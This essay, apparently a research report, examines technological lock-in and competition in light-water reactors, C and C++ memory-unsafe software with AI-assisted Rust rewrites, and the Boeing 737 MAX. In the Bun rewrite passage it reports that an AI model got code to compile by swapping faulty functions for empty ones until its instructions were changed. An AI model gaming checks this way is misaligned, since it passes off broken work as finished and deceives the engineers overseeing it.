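Much of the early rivalry was between states. Gillespie and colleagues list American technological competitiveness among the aims of the federal programme. Britain opened its first plant, at Calder Hall, in 1956, only four years after deciding to build it. The plant's main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. According to Soft Machines, the British programme moved this fast by cutting corners, and the country is still paying to clean up the waste.

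The first important customer for light-water reactors was the US Navy, where Hyman Rickover picked a reactor small and reliable enough for a submarine. That is different from a company lowering a safety standard to keep up with a competitor. The push for a civilian plant better fits the argument that competition locks in flawed technology, because the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research and did not get it. But nobody knows whether that research would have led to a safer plant or a different choice.

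General Electric and Westinghouse competed on price, and Gillespie and colleagues found no clear advantage for either company's design. Their account gives evidence of over-optimism about costs, but not of either company cutting safety to compete with the other.

The clearest example of haste is the fast breeder, a type of reactor that lost to light water. It has no moderator and can produce more fuel than it uses. In 1955 the core of an experimental American breeder melted. The AEC's safety advisers recommended more research, but in 1956 the AEC signed a contract for a large breeder, Fermi 1 in Michigan, before the licensing hearings had finished. The core of Fermi 1 partly melted in 1966. Political pressure for quick results may therefore have lowered standards across several designs, but that would not explain why light water won.

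General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner would have to pay, and the government would cover damage above the cap. The lowest estimate Gillespie and colleagues cite for the value of this protection is about $14 billion up to 2005, in 2010 dollars. They put the AEC's spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972 at $12.7 billion. The cap probably weakened the companies' financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, but it also applied to other types of reactor.

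### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe this directly, because the other designs never had 50 years of heavy investment. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it favours light water:

- **1954:** A summary of early studies put the cost of electricity from a boiling-water reactor, a type of light-water reactor, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder came to 0.65, a pressurised-water reactor to 0.68 and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor to 1.03. The author of the summary warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of error.
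- **1957:** A later comparison was less favourable to light water. Cowan points out that it assumed fairly small water-cooled plants, which probably made them look expensive.
- **1962:** Britain's atomic energy agency judged that a heavy-water design had better development potential than light water.
- **Up to 1987:** Heavy-water reactors had produced a larger share of their maximum possible output than light-water reactors. The gap was smaller when Cowan compared averages for each country, because light-water reactors in Belgium and Sweden had done extremely well. These figures do not account for differences in regulation.
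- **From the mid-1980s:** Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were more reliable than other types, after a poor start.

Heavy water's output results are the most impressive, because it did better with much less development, but output is only one measure. Heavy-water reactors get more energy from each kilogram of mined uranium but leave much more used fuel per unit of electricity. Their pressure tubes are cheaper to build than a large pressure vessel but have not proved as durable. Which design is better depends partly on how much a country values cheap fuel, low construction costs and less waste.

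Gillespie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cowan. They found that light water was the most economical and reliable technology in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. Two of its demonstration plants, Dresden in Illinois and Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, were complete by 1961. The alternatives did much less well:

| Demonstration plant | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
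| Hallam | Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | Equipment failures and delays. The AEC abandoned the design in 1964 |
| Piqua | Cooled and moderated by an organic liquid | Long delay in starting. The AEC ended support for the design in 1963 |
| Fermi 1 | Fast breeder | Core meltdown in 1966. It never entered commercial operation |
| Carolinas-Virginia | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |
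| Peach Bottom | High-temperature gas-cooled | Completed in 1967, after the turnkey sales |

The AEC gave several alternatives a real trial and most failed, which is a serious problem for the view that light water won only because it came first. But the trials weren't equal. Engineers had been running experimental light-water reactors since 1953 and were learning from the navy's ships, while most alternatives had one demonstration plant each. A prototype can fail because its design is bad or because nobody has yet solved its early problems. When one light-water variant, Pathfinder, failed, the AEC kept developing the others. The AEC then narrowed the field before the commercial market opened, so utilities could never compare mature versions of the different types.

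Britain and Canada chose other designs, and the evidence from their experience is also mixed. In the 1960s Britain chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light water. The economist David Henderson later called this one of the worst errors of British policy, and the first plants went badly. But Torness, one of the last, had a budget of £1.1 billion in 1980, not very different from the final cost of Britain's only pressurised-water plant, Sizewell B, according to Soft Machines. Both took eight years to build. The cost comparison is rough because it sets a budget against a final cost.

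Britain's choice of gas-cooled reactors was itself partly a result of lock-in. Its engineers knew the design well because they had built such reactors to make plutonium. They also thought gas cooling was technically better and had doubts about the safety of pressurised water. The British programme therefore shows that a country can get locked in to a design other than light water, but it isn't a neutral test of which design is best.

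Canada is a better example of a lasting alternative. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, counts 17 operating reactors there, all heavy-water reactors of the Canadian Candu type. Worldwide, the World Nuclear Association counts 47 heavy-water reactors out of 438. They have been good enough to stay in use, but have not shown a large enough advantage to persuade most other countries to switch.

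Light-water reactors look locked in, because a rival design would have to match the experience, suppliers and regulation they have built up over decades. But nobody has shown that the world would have been better off with another design. If it would have been, this is probably what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, because people in the 1950s could not have known which design would turn out best, and replacing the existing plants now would be extremely expensive.

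### Did the design hold nuclear power back?

American utilities bought all their commercial reactors of that era between 1963 and 1975. They cancelled the few they ordered later, mainly because of cost. In constant dollars, plants begun in 1966–67 cost an average of $623 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974–75 cost $2,346. The learning that Cowan describes may have made plants cheaper than they would otherwise have been, but other causes pushed costs up much faster.

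Some of those causes stem from the design. A small core that can melt when it loses water needs emergency cooling and backup equipment. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required changes to reactors, including some still under construction, which added to costs and delays. But the accident cannot explain why orders for new reactors stopped, because they had stopped four years earlier. Safety rules had also become stricter before the accident, but Gillespie and colleagues could not separate the cost of regulation from that of the plants' growing complexity.

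Companies also built bigger plants because they expected large reactors to cost less per kilowatt. A 1986 analysis by the US Energy Information Administration found that a 25% larger reactor would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken equally long to build. But it took about 18% longer, and the delay raised costs by 22%, so the larger reactor cost about 7% more per kilowatt.

Construction management mattered too. Half of the 61 utilities with nuclear plants bought only one reactor, so they could not apply what they had learned to another. Only seven managed their own construction, which the 1986 analysis associated with costs about 35% lower. Growth in American electricity use also slowed, from about 7.4% a year before the 1973 oil embargo to an average of 2.9% a year between 1975 and 2000, and many of the planned plants were no longer needed.

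Public opposition is harder to attribute to the light-water design. Meltdowns at light-water plants clearly added to the opposition, but Californians were already campaigning against a proposed plant at Bodega Bay in 1963. People also worried about radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, which would have been concerns with any of the main designs.

Most of South Korea's reactors are light-water reactors, yet Gillespie and colleagues note that its construction costs have been lower and more predictable. Light-water reactors therefore don't have to become unaffordable. The design probably contributed to the American decline through extra safety systems and public fear, but nobody has measured by how much. Poor management and falling demand would have hurt any type of reactor.

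Light-water reactors were adopted despite their weakness, even though nuclear power is a safety-critical sector. Companies built the reactors, regulators added protections, and electricity customers paid much of the cost of both. People living near the plants faced the remaining risk, and at Fukushima many of them lost their homes.

### Has anything ended light water's dominance?

No other design has displaced the light-water reactor so far. The World Nuclear Association counts 373 light-water reactors among the 438 reactors that can operate, with 91% of the total capacity. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, cites an IAEA total of 415 reactors in operation, which is lower because the IAEA counts suspended reactors separately. As of mid-November 2026, seven of the eight most recent construction starts in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* were for light-water reactors.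 One was a small boiling-water reactor at Darlington in Canada, a country known for its heavy-water reactors.

In an article for Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg considered three possible ways out of the lock-in, taken from later work by Cowan and Staffan Hultén. The first is a crisis in the existing technology. Lindberg doubted that this would help, because after an accident the public and politicians tend to turn against nuclear power as a whole. The second is regulation, but regulators wrote many of their detailed rules with light-water reactors in mind, which makes it harder to license other designs. The third is a niche where a different reactor does something light-water reactors do poorly, such as supplying very hot steam to a factory.

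Some work on other designs has moved forward in 2026, most of it with government backing. According to the Japanese industry association JAIF (2026), India started building two more heavy-water reactors in March and achieved the first chain reaction in a 500-megawatt sodium-cooled breeder in April, though the breeder was not yet in commercial operation. China began building a 600-megawatt gas-cooled plant at Xuwei in November. In the United States, TerraPower received approval in March for a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Canary Media's *TerraPower's novel reactor is a big test for the nuclear revival* reports that it has already run into difficulties.

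A project in Texas comes closest to the niche that Lindberg described. In November the NRC (2026) issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. X-energy wants to build four of these reactors to supply electricity and heat to a Dow chemical plant. The project has federal support, as the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) notes, and the NRC reviewed it in less than 18 months. But the plant still needs an operating licence and would not be complete until well into the 2030s. Dow probably won't decide whether to go ahead before 2028, according to Martucci's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* (2026).

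## Software in memory-unsafe languages

Programmers wrote most of the world's operating systems, web browsers and network software in C, a programming language from the early 1970s, or its successor C++. Both languages let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. These memory errors account for a large share of serious security flaws, so the evidence of a harmful defect is much stronger here than for light-water reactors. There is also better evidence that the lock-in can be escaped. Google has sharply reduced memory errors in Android, its phone operating system, without rewriting all the old code, and in 2026 AI made rewriting much cheaper.

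### What a memory error is

A program keeps its data in numbered slots in memory. Suppose a C program sets aside four slots for a list of scores, and the next slot happens to record whether the user is an administrator (0 for no, 1 for yes).

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Score | Score | Score | Score | Administrator? |
| Before the error | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
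| After the program writes 1 as a fifth score | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

C does not check whether the fifth score fits in the four-place list, so the program writes it into slot 5, which makes the user an administrator. More often, this kind of error makes the program crash or give a wrong answer. But an attacker who can influence what the program writes may be able to take control of it.

Another common error is "use after free", in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses the old address, where another part of the program may have since stored something else.

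C and C++ permit these errors because they leave memory management to the programmer and skip checks that would slow the program down. Java and Python check the length of a list every time a program uses it. They also rely on garbage collection, which automatically frees memory only when nothing refers to it. This adds work while the program runs, and Microsoft (2019) considers the added work too much for the core of an operating system and other low-level software.

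Rust, a language whose first stable version came out in 2015, does not use garbage collection. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when that owner is no longer in use. The compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program a machine can run, rejects code that might use the data afterwards. Low-level work sometimes requires programmers to relax some of these rules, which they can do in sections marked "unsafe".

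### How C spread

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, created C to write the Unix operating system. C programs ran fast on the small computers of the time, and people could move both C and Unix to new kinds of computer fairly easily.

The best-known explanation of why C and Unix succeeded is Richard Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better*, part of an article published in 1991. Gabriel had helped design Common Lisp, a language that lost ground to C. Common Lisp's designers wanted "the right thing", which meant a system that was correct and simple to use, even if its inner workings had to be complicated. The designers of C and Unix cared most about simple inner workings and would give up a little correctness to get them.

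Gabriel's example is an interruption during a long operation. In a "right thing" system, the operating system backs out and resumes the operation later. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and every program had to check for it and try again. This kept Unix simple by giving programmers more to remember. C similarly relies on programmers to manage memory correctly.

A simple system is easy to bring to new machines, including small and slow ones. Gabriel thought C and Unix offered 50% to 80% of what people wanted, which was enough for them to spread. Users then got used to the faults, and popularity attracted people who could improve the system. According to Gabriel, Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers in 1987, but many more experts wanted to work on the C ones. This is a case of Arthur's increasing returns, in which simplicity provided the early lead.

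Gabriel admitted to caricaturing the C approach, but thought it was the better way to develop software. He also called his own article dangerously wrong in *Worse is Better is Worse*, which he wrote under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki. Skipping the checks may well have been sensible on the computers of the 1970s, but it became harder to defend as computers got faster and the internet exposed them to attackers.

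### Why companies left the cost with users

By then software companies had little reason to make their products secure, as Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, and is expensive to switch away from. Such markets tend to have one big winner, so it is often rational for a company to release a product early and fix it later. Anderson summed up the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

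The winner also needs other companies to write programs for its system. Strict security makes their work harder, so Windows 95 and 98 came with little or no security support. Buyers could not easily judge security, which is an example of the lemons problem. Independent evaluations did not solve this problem when the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, because the vendor could look for the most lenient one.

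Anderson's evidence on cash machines shows how much liability matters. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in America but on the customer in Britain, where proving the bank wrong was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. This fits Gans's case for liability.

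Rivalry doesn't explain why C lacked memory checks. A legal settlement kept AT&T out of the computer business while Bell Labs was developing C, so C's designers weren't racing a competitor to market. Rivalry probably helped the flaw survive, because a company that stopped to rebuild its software would have fallen behind. But Anderson argues this mostly from economic reasoning, and doesn't identify a company that would have chosen a safer language if its rivals had done so too.

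### The cost of staying and the cost of leaving

Memory errors caused about 70% of the security flaws that Microsoft fixed and entered in the public register of vulnerabilities. Microsoft found that this share had barely changed in more than a decade, despite code reviews, training and automated checks. Chromium is the browser project behind Google Chrome. Its *Memory safety* reports that memory errors also caused around 70% of 912 serious flaws since 2015, and that half of those errors were use-after-free bugs.

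The share can be much lower. The developers of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data over the internet, confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of them, or 17%.

Fixing errors one at a time is also a poor defence. Anderson gives the example of a large program with a million bugs. A defender who finds 100,000 of them has only a 10% chance of having found the bug that an attacker finds. Anderson suggested that a single change to the compiler might remove a whole class of bugs, which is roughly what a memory-safe language does.

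Chromium's developers instead tried to limit the damage by running parts of the browser in separate compartments, so that an attacker who broke into one could not reach the others. Each compartment uses extra memory and computing power, and the developers said they were reaching the limits of this approach.

Replacing C code is expensive because there is so much of it. The JavaScript runtime Bun, which runs JavaScript code, allows a rough estimate of the work. It had 535,496 lines in Zig, a newer language that also leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that translating it by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not add features or fix security problems. At that rate, translating the roughly 35 million lines of Windows 2000 would take one engineer nearly 200 years, and large programs are often harder to translate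 per line than small ones. Programmers would also have to learn the new language, and connecting it to the remaining C++ code would take more work.

Memory-unsafe languages are a clear case of lock-in for software that could have used Java or another garbage-collected language. The case is weaker for low-level software before 2015, because until Rust matured, no widely used language combined C's speed with full memory safety. Ada, which the US Defense Department sponsored, checked array bounds in the 1980s but did not rule out use after free.

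### Cars, spacecraft and hospitals

Safety-critical industries such as carmaking and aerospace used C despite the flaw, but under restrictive coding rules. MISRA C, which a British motor industry group first published in 1998, forbids programs from requesting new memory while running, which removes most opportunities for use after free. Gerard Holzmann's *Power of Ten* rules, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2006, allow such requests only at start-up. They also require a fixed upper limit on every loop so that automated tools can check that it will end.

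Programmers who follow these rules give up much of C's convenience, and the rules would be impractical for a web browser, because its developers cannot predict how much memory a page will need. But the rules show that demanding customers can make a flawed technology safer without replacing it, if they are willing to pay for the extra work.

Hospitals were less protected because they also depend on ordinary office computers. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a memory error in Windows. British health officials estimated that it caused about 19,000 appointments to be cancelled, affecting patients who had no say in which programming language Microsoft used. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

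### Changing only the new code

Android has made substantial progress on this problem. Google began to prioritise memory-safe languages in Android in 2019, when memory errors made up 76% of its vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The number of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50, as The Hacker News (2025) also reports, so the share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common. The share dropped below 20% in 2025.

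Google did this mainly by using safer languages for new code. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust. By 2025 Google's own developers were adding Rust about as fast as C++, but the old C and C++ code remained.

Writing new code in a memory-safe language can reduce a system's memory errors even if nobody translates the old code, because old code tends to get safer as people find and fix its flaws. Suppose a system contains 1,000 hidden memory errors. Each year engineers remove a fifth of them, but new C code adds another 200, so the total stays at 1,000. If the engineers write all new code in a memory-safe language instead, the total falls to 800 after one year, 640 after two and 328 after five.

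Each new component makes the system safer immediately, whereas a few modern coal wagons would have done little for Britain's railways. A phone can also run Rust and C++ side by side, while adopters in Arthur's model cannot combine competing technologies.

Google's engineers found that Rust, the safer language, also saved them work. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than similar-sized changes in C++, and that engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google did not assign languages at random, however, and Rust may have gone to newer components that are easier to change. Vander Stoep's estimate that Rust has over 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ is also uncertain, because it rests on one near miss in about 5 million lines of Rust, and attackers and researchers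 have had much longer to search the C and C++ code.

Even so, the results suggest that the economics of old and new code differ. It can make sense to keep C code that works when rewriting it would cost more than it saves, which is second-degree path dependence. If Google's experience applies elsewhere, companies that still choose C++ for new components may be passing up an improvement that pays for itself, which would come close to third-degree path dependence.

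Governments have mostly relied on persuasion. In 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged software makers not to put off the problem for another decade, while accepting that no single approach would suit every product. It later asked them to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026. The software company Curtail notes that this is guidance, not law, although federal agencies could require their software suppliers to follow it. Google had started working on memory safety years earlier, so the guidance cannot explain Android's improvement.

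### AI and the cost of rewriting

In spring 2025, AI was still poor at translating whole programs. In a test of 100 C projects, the best model translated 15% into working Rust on its first attempt and 37% after a chance to correct its mistakes, according to Larson (2025), *Translating C to Rust*. Later that year, *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) found that when one AI-based tool's translation failed some tests, developers could finish the translation in 4.5 hours on average.

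In May 2026, Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun into Rust in 11 days, according to Bun (2026). Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. At Anthropic's public prices, this would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the Rust version is in wide use. Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June, and a stable public release followed in the summer.

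The process needed close supervision. At one point the model got code to compile by replacing functions that contained errors with empty ones, and Sumner had to change its instructions to stop this. Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely considers strong tests and an engineer who knows the program well to be essential. The first translation stayed close to the Zig original, so the team still had to reduce the amount of unsafe code.

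The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. If a company can switch languages in a couple of weeks, its early choice matters much less.

Stenberg is more sceptical. In autumn 2026 an outside developer published an AI translation of curl, reportedly for $8,600. It turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, but in that time curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs that the translation still had. Stenberg argues that users depend on the people who maintain a program, and that copying the code does not replace them. This is a strong objection to a rival version by outsiders, but it matters less when the original developers make the switch, as they did with Bun.

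Google's translation of giflib, a small library for displaying GIF images, from C to Rust shows the security benefit more directly. Engineers used the Gemini model to translate about 3,000 lines of code, corrected some of the work by hand and compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that the tests exposed a memory error in the C version. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw, but Google's systems were already running the Rust version and were not vulnerable. The Rust version was about as fast as the C version.

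AI is also making it harder to keep using old code, because it finds flaws so quickly. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found more than 100 flaws in one component of Linux. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, old code will become safe sooner. If they can't, waiting for old code to improve becomes riskier and the case for translating it grows.

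Rust has flaws too. A mistake in its compiler, which the title of Faisal's article refers to, let supposedly safe code read freed memory. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors that a Microsoft team found with AI. Many logic errors are also still possible in memory-safe languages. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced some of its basic commands with Rust versions. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that these versions have had 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors.

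No rival has displaced C and C++; Linux, Windows and Android are adding Rust alongside them. But lock-in that depends mainly on the work of rewriting code will probably not last as long as it used to. The think tank IFP argues that checking translations now takes more human time than producing them, and that the market will not pay for this checking in many critical libraries, which have few security staff. Old programs with few tests, whose authors left long ago, may therefore be the last to change.

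## The Boeing 737 MAX and learning systems in aircraft

A government agency must certify an airliner as safe before anyone can sell it, which is not true of most software. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, suggest that competition can lower safety even under this requirement, so regulation may not be a reliable way to stop a race to the bottom. Yet flying has also become much safer over decades of fierce competition, and regulators still keep AI that learns from data out of an airliner's most critical functions.

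### Why Boeing updated a 1960s design

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing model, the 737, dated from 1967. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that it was hard to find a compelling case for giving the 737 new engines too. He preferred to build a new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

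That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing changed its plan. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, including 100 of the updated 737s. An industry analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

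*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest public account of what followed. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The report describes two strong incentives to change as little as possible.

The Changed Product Rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets a new version of an old aircraft avoid some current safety requirements if meeting them would be impractical. Most modern airliners have an alerting system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that adding one to the MAX would involve considerable cost, risk delay and require more pilot training. Boeing planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA granted the exception.

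The other incentive came from airlines, which wanted their pilots to move from the old 737 to the MAX without expensive sessions in a flight simulator. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, so the penalty would have been about 7% to 8% of that profit. The FAA eventually approved a computer course of about two hours.

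### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low because in 1967 passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep.

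Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. There were two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the pilots raised the nose but the reading stayed high, MCAS could push it down again.
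4. Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. But most did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's approval.

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that was off by 21 degrees. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches that disabled it. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings, but not that the crew had used the switches. The following day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

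In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

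### What rivalry caused

There is good evidence that competition with Airbus shaped the MAX. Boeing was planning a new aircraft until it risked losing American Airlines' business, and the fear of falling behind Airbus then drove the schedule. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, because a new function could have required more certification work and training. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House Committee that avoiding simulator training was a design objective. That objective also counted against a backup airspeed system, which might have required such training.

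The reliance on one sensor is harder to blame on competition from Airbus. Every MAX already had a second sensor, and Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it use both. Boeing could probably have done this from the start without falling behind. One of its engineers had raised the problem in 2015. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", although federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the rules did not require it to. After redesigning MCAS in 2016, Boeing did not reassess what would happen if parts failed. Competition may have encouraged these engineering and management failures, but it did not make them necessary.

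A shortage of money doesn't explain them either. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Boeing was short of time because airlines could buy the A320neo sooner than a new Boeing, but some of the pressure to cut costs came from shareholders.

Delegated certification was another cause. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, and some of them knew of concerns about MCAS that they did not pass on. There was also a dispute within the FAA over another aircraft, the 787. On 22 February 2019 FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in the wings from lightning, but FAA managers overruled them a week later. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, which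 one FAA official saw as a way of putting pressure on the agency.

Airbus is a rough comparison. It was in the same rivalry and also put new engines on a 1980s design, the A320, but the resulting A320neo had no comparable disaster. Rivalry made a hurried update attractive to Boeing, but the two 737 MAX crashes would not have happened without poor engineering and weak oversight.

Official inquiries disagreed about how much the Changed Product Rule mattered. A committee set up by the US Department of Transportation reported that all the experts it asked said certifying the MAX as a completely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet modern rules on crew alerts. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing and the FAA had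 followed the rule, but that the rule did not make them properly examine how all the changes would work together. Republicans on the House committee called its report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

An unfinished FAA review, dated a month before the second crash, found no breach of the regulations. If that is right, the minimum standard was too low. A rule that binds every competitor stops them from going below the minimum, but it doesn't address hazards the minimum leaves out. Such a rule can also give companies a reason to design around it, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as a small change.

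### Is the 737 locked in?

The 737 has a mild form of lock-in. Airlines have mechanics, spare parts and trained pilots for it, and each small update costs less than a new design, partly because of the certification rules. Boeing had a credible alternative in the new aircraft it was planning, but choosing it in 2011 would have cost $7 billion more and made customers wait.

In hindsight that might have been cheaper, because by January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. But most of that cost came from how Boeing designed MCAS and presented it to regulators, not from the age of the 737, so a carefully designed update might have been a good decision. The case looks more like second-degree path dependence than a market failure that anyone could have corrected cheaply.

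The MAX entered a safety-critical sector despite its flaw. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders by the time the FAA certified the aircraft, and passengers and crews bore the harm. Airlines couldn't see the danger. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft for over a year without telling its customers about the fault. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert essential for safety, but the case shows how much less even an expert buyer may know than the seller, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

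Crashes and regulatory action ended the use of the original MCAS. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, with new software and compulsory simulator training. But the aircraft's older design remained in use. Congress passed a law requiring modern crew alerts on airliners certified after December 2022, then exempted two further versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

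### Why competition has not made flying more dangerous

Over a longer period, aviation is strong evidence against the idea that competition usually lowers safety. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that in 1968–77 a passenger boarding a flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on it. By 2018–22 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though both MAX crashes fell in that period. The United States began lifting its controls on fares and routes in 1978, so much of the improvement came while American airlines were competing harder.

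A 2022 industry report cited in MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* put the risk at 0.11, which means that someone could take a flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes the risk on US airlines over a recent five-year period as almost zero. There are still exceptions, such as the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people.

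Three institutions help to explain this record, and each interrupts the argument about racing at a different point.

Certification applies the same minimum safety standards to every competitor. If Boeing and Airbus both have to show that an aircraft can fly safely after an engine fails, neither can save money by skipping the work.

Accident investigation lets the whole industry learn from one company's mistake. Under international rules, investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and they normally publish what they find. Airlines and regulators share reports of near misses so they can correct a problem before it kills anyone. Because crashes are public, a manufacturer cannot hide its safety record for long, although customers may find out too late.

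Liability makes manufacturers pay for some of the harm. Boeing had no liability cap like the one the Price-Anderson Act gave nuclear companies, and grounded aircraft cost it far more than designing MCAS more carefully would have. But the threat of such costs did not prevent the crashes, so it cannot replace inspection.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement these institutions caused. Jet engines became more reliable, and better radar, weather forecasts and navigation would have saved lives under almost any system. The MAX is some evidence that oversight matters, because safety failed where the FAA depended heavily on information from the manufacturer. Regulation can probably stop a race to the bottom when inspectors know enough to find hazards and are independent enough to act on them.

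### Hunt's search for a race in aviation AI

Will Hunt tested this argument for AI in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study from the University of California, Berkeley. Hunt interviewed aviation experts to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt unsafe systems.

Hunt found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a slow race to the top, in which companies invested in safety research and standards. Gupta (2020), who summarised the study, describes this finding as preliminary. Companies were starting with less critical uses, such as route planning and predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a part will need attention. This let them develop safety practices before applying AI to flight controls. Gupta also stresses that countries need compatible standards because aircraft and their parts cross borders.

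The study supports the view that strict regulation changes what companies compete on. An aircraft maker gains nothing by finishing an AI pilot first if it cannot get the system certified, but it may gain from helping to write the standard. Still, interviews can miss shortcuts that companies keep to themselves, as Boeing did with MCAS. Hunt also studied an industry that had barely begun to use AI in critical functions. Regulation will face a harder test when a company has a product ready and a rival is close to approval.

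### Why a neural network breaks the chain

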